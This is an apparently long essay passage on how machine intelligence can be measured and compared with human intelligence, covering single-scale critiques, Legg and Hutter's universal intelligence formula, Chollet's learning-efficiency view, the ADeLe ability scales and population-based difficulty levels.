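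Open problems largely avoid that difficulty. If nobody had found the answer, it wasn't in the training text, and no programmer had thought of it first, as one had with the pun. The new mathematics is therefore evidence of how models reach their answers as well as of what they can do, although a mathematician guided Claude's work on the Riemann proof. This evidence covers only mathematics. Lappin reports that when models judge whether one sentence follows from another, they do well on material like their training data but quickly get worse on material from elsewhere. The same model may well use a general method for one task and a shortcut for another.

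### Errors in both directions

A method can be general without being the one people use. Millière and Rathkopf use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. In their example, a model that had stored a huge list of sums would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum not in the list. It would be competent if it had instead learned a procedure for adding any two numbers, even if no person had ever added that way.

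Both mechanisms appeared in a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorised answers and later formed a general procedure. For a while it did poorly on new sums even though it already contained a method for solving them, because the memorised answers interfered. Its performance improved once training had removed those answers, so a tester who saw only the scores would have thought the network learned the method later than it did.

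Millière and Rathkopf think researchers look hard for successes that come from shortcuts, but tend to overlook failures caused by test conditions unrelated to the ability being measured.

One of their cases concerns sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where "holds" has to agree with "man". Lakretz and colleagues found that language models fell below chance when the inner clause was lengthened like this, while people usually did better. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, which the models had not. Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt and found that models did as well as people or better. Some of the improvement may be due to the model, since Lappin's account shows that Lakretz's team had tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, while Lampinen used versions of a later model, Chinchilla.

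A model's failure on a test can be hard to interpret. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on puzzles in which a change made to one string of letters must be applied to another. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy and had succeeded earlier because they were familiar with the usual order. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool. Both explanations fit the drop in scores, but a tester can separate them by letting the model run a short program that does the counting. If the model then solves the puzzles, counting was the obstacle.

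### Evidence that would change minds

Vannacci would accept that a machine has general intelligence if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. Perhaps nothing could meet this condition, since everything a model does results from its mechanism, just as everything a person does presumably results from their brain.

A machine could meet Block's standard. He thought the table lacked a certain richness of processing, which he didn't claim to define but connected with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. Researchers can look for such principles inside a model, but finding a pattern that looks like a general procedure isn't enough. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can read patterns out of a network that contribute little to what it does. It would be stronger evidence if disabling the supposed procedure made the model fail only on the problems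 that need it. Maudlin sets a harder standard, a process suitably similar to our own, and admits that we don't yet understand how ours works.

The opposite findings should make defenders of the models less confident. If researchers traced a model's correct answers to near-copies in its training text, or if its scores collapsed when they changed details that don't affect the solution, those answers would no longer be evidence of a general ability. Likewise, if the decisive step in one of the celebrated proofs turned up in a forgotten paper in the model's training text, much of the credit would go to the paper's author, as it does to the programmer who thought of the pun.

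## The view that intelligence has no single scale

Even if a model's answers are good evidence of intelligence, an overall verdict has to combine its successes, such as proving theorems, with its failures, such as miscounting coffee mugs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue that nobody can do this without making arbitrary choices. They reject what they call the linear model, in which every intelligent being has a place, at least roughly, on a line from less to more intelligent. Much writing about the future of AI depends on this model. Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, for example, describe a climb from narrow AI, such as a chess program, to human-level AI and then to superintelligence. Forecasts of an exponential "intelligence explosion" also depend on it, because they assume that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow.

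### Problems with "human level"

People have moved the human mark on this line as machines approached it. Chess seemed a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. This is a weak objection on its own, since people can have a good reason to change a standard. The Google researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers, so playing well is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine.

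A more serious complaint is that the standard favours what humans do well. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why the standard isn't based on apes. People learn languages easily, but they read slowly, can keep few things in mind at once and are poor at abstract logic. They would also do badly at echolocation if the standard were based on dolphins.

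Human standards are still useful for some questions. Somebody who wants to know whether a machine could do an accountant's job should compare it with accountants. The complaint applies when people treat the result as a measure of intelligence in general.

It is also unclear which abilities such a measure should include. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it shows intelligence. But they see no reason to assume that this ability and the ability to solve verbal puzzles form a single quantity. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human cognition and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

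### How the weights decide the winner

To produce a single score, a tester has to divide mental work into types of task, measure each type and decide how much each counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a "Model X" that rates a system's intelligence at 3.56. They argue that there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

An invented example shows how easily this happens. Suppose a model and a person take three tests, each marked out of 100.

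| | Mathematics | Writing | Vision | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95 | 80 | 40 | 71.7 | 79.5 |
| Person | 60 | 70 | 95 | 75.0 | 70.0 |

The person is ahead if the tests count equally, and the model is ahead if mathematics counts for half. If mathematics and writing are weighted equally, the person leads only when vision counts for more than about 29% of the total. No fact about the model or the person determines whether vision should count for more or less than that.

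Even if everyone agreed on equal weights, the scores would still depend on how hard each test is. Suppose the tester replaces the vision test with a harder one, on which the person scores 70 and the model 30. The model now leads by 68.3 to 66.7, although neither of them has changed.

Some comparisons have the same result however the types of task are weighted. Kelly and colleagues found that, on the sixteen-in-a-row standard of *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on all four broad types of task. Astra scored 98.3% to Flash-Lite's 46.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, and 90.2% to 4.1% on visual tasks.

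GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon are harder to rank. They scored 76.4% and 76.6% overall, a difference well within the margin of error, but Terra did better on visual tasks and Argon on reasoning and language. The benchmark has 136 sets of questions. If it had ten more visual sets, and each model did as well on them as on the existing visual sets, Terra would have scored higher overall.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument rules out ranking every mind against every other, but it allows many particular rankings.

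The choice of weights also matters less when abilities are correlated. If the people who did best in mathematics also did best in writing and vision, most weightings would put everybody in nearly the same order. People's scores on different mental tests correlate, and researchers have found a general factor across language models too. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one number for each model. But these findings compare people with other people and models with other models, so each group could have its own scale even if no single scale ranked both.

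### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence more familiar the more it resembles ours, either in how it behaves or in how it works. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate, as our ancestors did. AI shares no such history with us, and they call it the strangest intelligence people have yet met. "Strange" describes a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses, not how capable it is.

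A silly error therefore doesn't disprove great ability. The paper's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. Some critics took this as proof that such programs had never learned what the labels meant. Ilyas and colleagues later showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

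Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that a bizarre error *on its own* reveals a blind spot and leaves open what else the system can do. If a model's defenders dismissed every failure as strangeness, no result could count against the model. Failures on many unrelated tasks would still be evidence of limited ability, and a single blind spot can still make a system unfit for a particular job.

The other consequence is that a high score in one area doesn't show ability elsewhere. In people, the puzzle-solving that IQ tests measure may go with a wider set of abilities, but that link may not hold for other systems. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a program made up of separate routines for shapes, number sequences and verbal analogies, which might get a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out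 in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that human tests are also designed on the assumption that the person taking them hasn't memorised much of the internet.

Mitchell adds that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI. She cites a study by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 190 regardless of their size. All the models they tested did substantially worse with such additions. Those models are now old, but the current ones in *Humanity's First Exam* sometimes make the opposite mistake and overlook a changed detail that does matter.

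Chen and colleagues can accept both consequences, since they rely on success in many areas and don't expect perfection. But they have to show that the areas where models succeed are a fair sample of human abilities, which is harder if models have unexpected strengths and weaknesses.

### Failures on questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* provides some of the best evidence that models' abilities are uneven in this way. Its 544 questions cover 20 kinds of task, such as counting objects, following arrows, sorting lists and noticing that an event never happened. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if a model answered it correctly sixteen times in a row, the same five averaged 86%.

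Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) or miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was nearly right, either off by one or wrong in a single element.

A model that failed one question usually answered the near-identical ones correctly. In at least 61% of the sets where it failed any question, each of the top twelve models had trouble with only one of the four. This supports Mitchell's claim about similar tasks, at least for near-identical questions. Her claim is too strong for broader areas, because a model's results in one area help predict its results in others. GPT-6.2 Astra was first or joint first on all four broad types of task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was last on three of them.

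The failures weren't just random slips either, since models from different companies tended to fail the same questions. In one set about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version of the question. The models got that version wrong on 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three versions only 11 times in total. Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four versions followed the same logic and had clear answers. Something about that version made it harder for models but not obviously harder for people, much as with the altered photographs.

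People scored 90.8% on the lead questions, which is lower than the best models scored on the whole exam in a single try. We therefore can't conclude that people are better than models at easy questions. People also made silly errors. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

Nobody gave people the sixteen-try test. If a person were right 90.8% of the time and made mistakes at random, the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row would be 21%. This shows how demanding the standard is, but it doesn't estimate how people would do, because real mistakes probably aren't random.

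Individual questions, as well as whole categories, differ in how hard they are for people and for models. Kelly and colleagues compared models' scores on questions that all four human volunteers had solved with their scores on questions that only three had solved. If difficulty for people predicted difficulty for models, the models should have done better on the first group, but they scored 89% on it and 93% on the second.

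Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses for as long as its architecture differs from ours. The weaknesses tested in this exam are shrinking quickly. On the strict standard for visual tasks, OpenAI's score rose from 73.9% with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's rose from 30.5% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% with Fable 5.2. Their prediction could still be right if testers keep finding new weaknesses as the old ones disappear.

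### A sum over all possible environments

The best-known attempt to put all minds on one scale is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they tried to use mathematics instead of human judgment to decide how much each environment counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence in almost the same way, but they don't think the results from different environments can be added up.

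Legg and Hutter treat every task as a game between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In their simplest example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. An agent's universal intelligence is

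Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. The weight is about one in a thousand for an environment that needs 10 bits and about one in a million for one that needs 20.

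There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but we think it is less likely to be right. The weights are meant to reward agents that reason this way.

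The formula gives sensible results in some simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, and suggest that we might not do especially well against some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for our own senses.

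Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Testers can accept approximations, but a more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and whose language fixes the lengths. If that language had a built-in command for chess, describing the chess environment would take only a few bits, and Deep Blue's score would rise.

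Changing the machine can lengthen the shortest programs by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Mathematicians can ignore such a constant for many purposes, but here it is in the exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Suppose one agent succeeds only in environment A and another only in environment B. If the shortest program for A is 5 bits long and the shortest for B is 10, the first agent scores 32 times as much as the second. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, the second agent scores 32 times as much as the first.

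Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking could change with the choice of machine, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large. They described an environment in which one first move brings full reward forever and another brings none, and chose weights that made this environment count for 99.9% of the total. Any agent that makes the right first move then scores above 0.999, whatever it does afterwards. With other weights, an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score, and AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the bottom.

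Leike and Hutter call the machines they used in such constructions unnatural. That would be a good defence of the measure if "natural machine" had an accepted definition, but they report that the search for one has failed. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

Legg and Joel Veness tried a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated environments at random from programs for one simple machine and found that the test behaved sensibly, even after small changes to the machine. This is encouraging because it was the first machine they had tried, but they acknowledge that it is a single data point.

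Even with a natural machine, the score would still favor simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, which is about the length of twelve typed characters. Yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments at or below that level.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The razor is advice about what to believe, and a person can follow it and still care most about success in complicated places such as hospitals. The formula precisely defines one kind of general ability, but different weights would define other kinds, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

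### Measuring how well a system learns

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. He measures learning instead of skill because, he argues, developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. Suppose two systems begin with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

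His paper introduced the first ARC benchmark, the forerunner of ARC-AGI-3. Its puzzles are meant to require little knowledge beyond what people are born with, so that neither people nor machines have an advantage from prior learning. This is a better way to compare them than counting the skills they already have. Someone still has to choose the tasks, though, and Chollet deliberately chose a human-like range. A system could also learn from few examples while using a lot of computing power, so a tester has to decide which kind of efficiency matters.

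The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports on a public argument in December 2025 about whether people are general learners at all. LeCun said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence" and that human generality was an illusion. As an example, he said people are terrible at chess because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain is general because its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that it was amazing people had invented chess at all.

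Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people, with limited memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that what a brain could learn with unlimited resources is irrelevant. In their view, we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards.

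The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hassabis is describing what a kind of system could learn in principle, and LeCun is describing what people can do in practice. Neither answer provides a scale for measuring intelligence. An ordinary laptop with enough added memory could also compute anything computable, so that property doesn't separate intelligent systems from others. People can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems, but the same is true of machines, so this limit tells us little about how the two compare.

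Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a goal in place of general intelligence. They define it as the ability to learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do at all. Like Chollet, they would measure how quickly a system learns, but they object to calling this general and to using human performance as the standard.

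They also predict that specialists will beat generalists, because any system must divide limited resources among its tasks. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system built to predict the shapes of proteins, supports this prediction. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against it, because Claude is a general-purpose model and still contributed to mathematics at the highest level.

Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal has the same gap as the others when used to rank systems. It counts only tasks that have "utility", and they leave it to others to define the term. Until somebody does, we can't use speed of learning to judge whether a system that learns a language in a day and surgery in a year is more or less intelligent than one that does the reverse.

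## The view that abilities can be compared one at a time on human scales

A tester can measure how fast those two systems learn languages on one scale and how fast they learn surgery on another, without ranking the systems overall. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly propose replacing the single number for people and machines with separate scales for abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and comprehension. Anyone who called a model superhuman would then have to name the ability and say how few people reach the model's level.

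### Which people "human level" refers to

In practice, "human level" usually means the level of the people who took the test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI researchers often test graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers because these people are easy to find. The choice of people can reverse a result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the subject average about 70%. A model that scored 60% would be below human level if compared with those experts, but well above it if compared with passers-by, most of whom could only guess.

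In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines in AI research. According to Romero and colleagues, Wei's team found small convenience samples, people and models tested on different sets of questions, and scores without uncertainty estimates. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that take images, 52 of which had no human baseline. Of the other 49, only one came with a time limit for the people and only one with their screen resolution, although either could easily affect how well somebody reads a picture. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard under which AI developers would state how many people took a test, how those people were recruited, what qualifications they had and how their test differed from the model's.

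Even if studies reported more clearly who the humans were, researchers would still disagree about who they should be. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on whether a system beats half, 90% or all of a group of skilled people. This suits questions about work because employers hire specialists for most jobs, as Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*. A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Romero and colleagues would use everybody alive. They concede that this includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which makes "human level" easier for AI to reach. A program that reads X-rays could beat 99% of the adults in Burnell's sample, few of whom would have studied medicine, and still be worse than most radiologists.

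### How ADeLe labels questions and models

Hernández-Orallo has worked for many years on tests that would suit any kind of subject. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, argue that IQ tests don't suit every kind of subject, and cite a very small program from 2003 that did fairly well on many of them. They also describe a prototype of a universal test, with tasks generated from mathematical principles, on which people did not clearly beat some simple learning programs, and they conclude that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. That conclusion is reasonable, but it shows that even researchers who want to avoid human standards check their tests against what they already believe about people.

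The group's current method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), starts from abilities with familiar names. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes its 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five are for branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a fully competent person would need to answer it.

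The first step is to label each question with the level it demands on every scale, from 0 for no demand to "5+" for very high demand. A written guide describes each level and gives three examples of it. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

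OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. As a check, five people labelled a sample and then agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's labels correlated with theirs at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale, so the model evidently applied the guides in much the same way as people did. This agreement doesn't establish that the steps between levels are equal, or that level 4 on one scale is as hard as level 4 on another.

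The second step is to find a model's ability on each scale. The tester gives the model all the questions and then, for each scale, keeps only those that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. If the model fails one of these, the most likely reason is that it lacks enough of that ability. The tester works out the share of correct answers at each level and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

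This left 3,785 questions for measuring knowledge of the natural sciences in Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability was estimated at 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions to the set would lower the percentage to below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3. Burden wanted this property when he asked for the largest maze a system can reliably solve.

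A tester who knows a model's abilities and a question's demands can explain a failure or predict one. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low, and its strength on the third won't make up for that.

To test this on a large scale, the researchers trained a simple program to predict from a question's labels whether a given model would answer it correctly. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. It averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched it on familiar kinds of question, but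 fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. These results are the best evidence for ADeLe, because ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a system will do on other tasks.

The successful predictions don't prove that there are 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the scales predict almost as well as the full set. They chose the scales in advance. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, their premise was that all cognitive tasks draw on a moderate number of basic capabilities that people, animals and machines may share. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could ask why the list should contain these abilities rather than others. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that every such list is "culture-laden", partly because they want people to understand it. A list can still be useful for prediction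 without being the only correct one, and nobody has to decide how much each ability counts towards a total.

The 15 models in the study are now old, and the most accurate was OpenAI's o1. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models that wrote out their reasoning were clearly better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested this last ability.

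### From levels to shares of humanity

ADeLe's levels come from written descriptions, so they don't yet tell us how a model compares with people. Zhou and colleagues had assumed, as a rule of thumb, that each step up a scale makes success about ten times rarer in the world's population. Romero and colleagues set out to check this and to give every scale the same unit. They define the level of a question as

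L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B, the base, is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, a question that everybody can answer is at level 0. One that a tenth of humanity can answer is at level 1, and one that only one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3, because 1/1,000 is 10⁻³.

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate p. One of their examples comes from PISA, an international test for 15-year-olds. Pupils had to work out how fast Bernard walks, given that his steps are 0.80 metres long and that, for men, the number of steps a minute divided by the step length in metres is about 140. He takes 112 steps a minute, so he covers 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Of the pupils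 sampled, 19% got it right, which would put the question at level 0.72 if the whole world were like them.

The language model receives the question, this success rate and a description of the pupils. It is instructed to estimate what percentage of all people would succeed under similar conditions, allowing for differences in age, schooling and health, and for how much adults forget after leaving school. The formula then converts the estimate into a level.

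The last step compares these levels with ADeLe's. For each ability, Romero and colleagues take the questions where that ability is the highest demand, average their estimated difficulty at each ADeLe level, and draw a straight line through the averages. The slope gives the base. If ADeLe's rule of thumb were right, every base would be 10, but the estimated bases ranged from about 1.3 to 32.

| Scale | Fitted base | How much rarer success becomes from level 1 to level 5 |
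|---|---|---|
| Volume (time needed) | 32 | about a million times |
| Attention | 17 | about 87,000 times |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | about 2,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 670 times |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | about 9 times |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | about 7 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | about 2.5 times |

A model with an ability of 4 on every scale would therefore not be equally good at everything by human standards, because a 4 for knowledge would be much rarer among people than a 4 for spatial reasoning. The bases are rough estimates, since each comes from a line fitted to at most five points. For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, so questions labelled harder seemed easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions.

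They also state that once the scales share a unit, current models compare better with people in knowledge than in other abilities. This is plausible, because a model learns from the writings of specialists in every field, while each person knows only a few fields. However, the paper's tables give the bases and the errors but no converted profiles of particular models, so the size of the gap is unclear.

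The finding also depends on treating rare knowledge as high ability. Fewer than one person in 1,000 speaks Finnish, so a question about the meaning of a common Finnish word would be above level 3 with a base of 10, even though small children in Helsinki could answer it. Solving a logic puzzle at the same level would be just as rare, but few people would call the two equally impressive. The problem is worst for knowledge, because what people know depends heavily on where they live and what they have studied.

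### How good the population estimates are

Romero and colleagues drew on five sources of human results and tested the language models' estimates on the three that let them compare groups of test-takers. They gave a model the success rate of one group, such as women, older people or the pupils of one country, and asked it to estimate the known rate for the whole sample. The table gives the range of average errors for the five language models they tested.

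| Source | Who took the test | Questions used | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Mostly students, many of them in the United States | 25 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 | 8.7 to 11.2 |
| TIMSS, a mathematics and science test | Pupils aged about 9 to 14 | 300 | 12.1 to 16.4 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 British adults aged 40 to 69 | 13 | not tested |
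| ReliabilityBench | 189 adults in Britain and the United States | 401 | not tested |

These errors can be compared with those of a simple baseline, which assumes that the whole sample did exactly as well as the group. On ICAR, the baseline is off by 6.8 points on average, and the language models' errors were smaller. On TIMSS, it is off by 12.9 points on average; two of the five models did slightly better and three did worse. The baseline also ordered the TIMSS questions by difficulty better than any of the models did. The comparison is approximate because the baseline figures are averages over countries, but it gives little reason to trust the adjustment on a varied international test.

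The accuracy of the estimates also varied by country. In a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, the estimates correlated with the real results at about 0.59. In another, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so the estimates were almost useless for telling which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest that better models and data could reduce it. The bias is a serious weakness in a scale meant for all of humanity, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

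Setting the scale is even harder than the task in these trials, where the model used one group's results to estimate the figure for a whole sample that always included that group. To set the scale, the model has to use schoolchildren's results to estimate the figure for people of every age, including those who never went to school, and nobody has the true figure to check the estimate against.

Both projects leave out questions that need a picture. This keeps the comparison fair to models that accept only text, but it removes the visual tasks that caused most of the models' errors in *Humanity's First Exam*. ADeLe's scale for spatial reasoning measures only what a system can work out from a written description, so a model could do well on it and still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Adding images would require new scales and new human data.

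Separate scales deal well with another of the exam's findings, that the kinds of task that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. This is hard to explain with a single scale of difficulty, but separate scales allow a system to be high on one and low on another. Within each scale, though, the questions that are harder for people must generally be harder for models too. Psychologists would want to establish measurement invariance before relying on that. Zhou and colleagues' curves provide some support, since models' success usually fell as the level rose.

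### Where the human scale ends

The world has about 8 billion people, so with a base of 10, a question that only one person could answer is at level 9.9. If nobody could answer it, p is zero and the formula gives no finite level. This is true for any base, though the highest finite level changes. With the fitted bases, it is about 14 for knowledge and 6.6 for volume.

This matters for superhuman systems because the problems that would best tell them apart are ones no person can solve. Before November 2026, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Some open problems are surely harder than others, but a scale based on human success rates can't rank them by difficulty.

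Real data run out much earlier. If UK Biobank had included a question at level 5, which one person in 100,000 can answer, we would expect only about two correct answers from its 168,415 participants, and at level 6 probably none. School tests don't come close to that level, because an examiner learns little from a question that everyone fails. Romero and colleagues therefore extrapolated their estimates for very hard questions from much easier ones.

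ADeLe can go further in principle, because someone could write a guide for level 7 or 8 without any human results. Zhou and colleagues see this as an advantage and describe the scales as never saturating. But their guides currently stop at "5+", and the strongest models in the study still answered many of those questions correctly. To fit a curve for such models, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half of the total weight. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends heavily on an assumption about questions nobody has written. Expert working time, the basis of time horizons, is another way to tie difficulty to people, and it also requires people who can do the task.

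### Ten abilities in one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) also divides intelligence into separate abilities, but then adds up the scores. It defines AGI as AI whose abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of research on how people's test scores correlate. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The paper scored two OpenAI models.

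| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only these two models in August 2026, so current models have no official score.

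The scores in each row are more informative than the total. A third of the 30-point gain came from vision, hearing and speech, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero for storing memories, which was a real gap at the time, since neither could learn something in one conversation and reliably remember it the following week. A system with no other gaps would score 90%, which sounds close to human, even though it couldn't form new memories.

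The equal weights are open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to any single score. Working memory and speed together make up a fifth of the total, but Zhou and colleagues think we learn little about AI systems from these two concepts. The weights don't matter at 100%, because a system needs full marks on everything to reach it. The definition therefore works better as a checklist than as a measure of how far a model has to go.

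It also stops at a much lower level than the population scale. GPT-5 already got the full 10% for mathematics, and a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this limit because they wanted to define human-level AI, not the combined skills of all experts.

Burnell and colleagues would measure ten faculties separately, including attention, learning and social cognition, and report the percentage of adults in their sample that a system beats on each. One of the group, Shane Legg, once proposed a single formula for all minds. A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some things that most people can do. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. The group considered requiring a system to match the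 best person in the sample, but the best score in a sample is hard to estimate with confidence.

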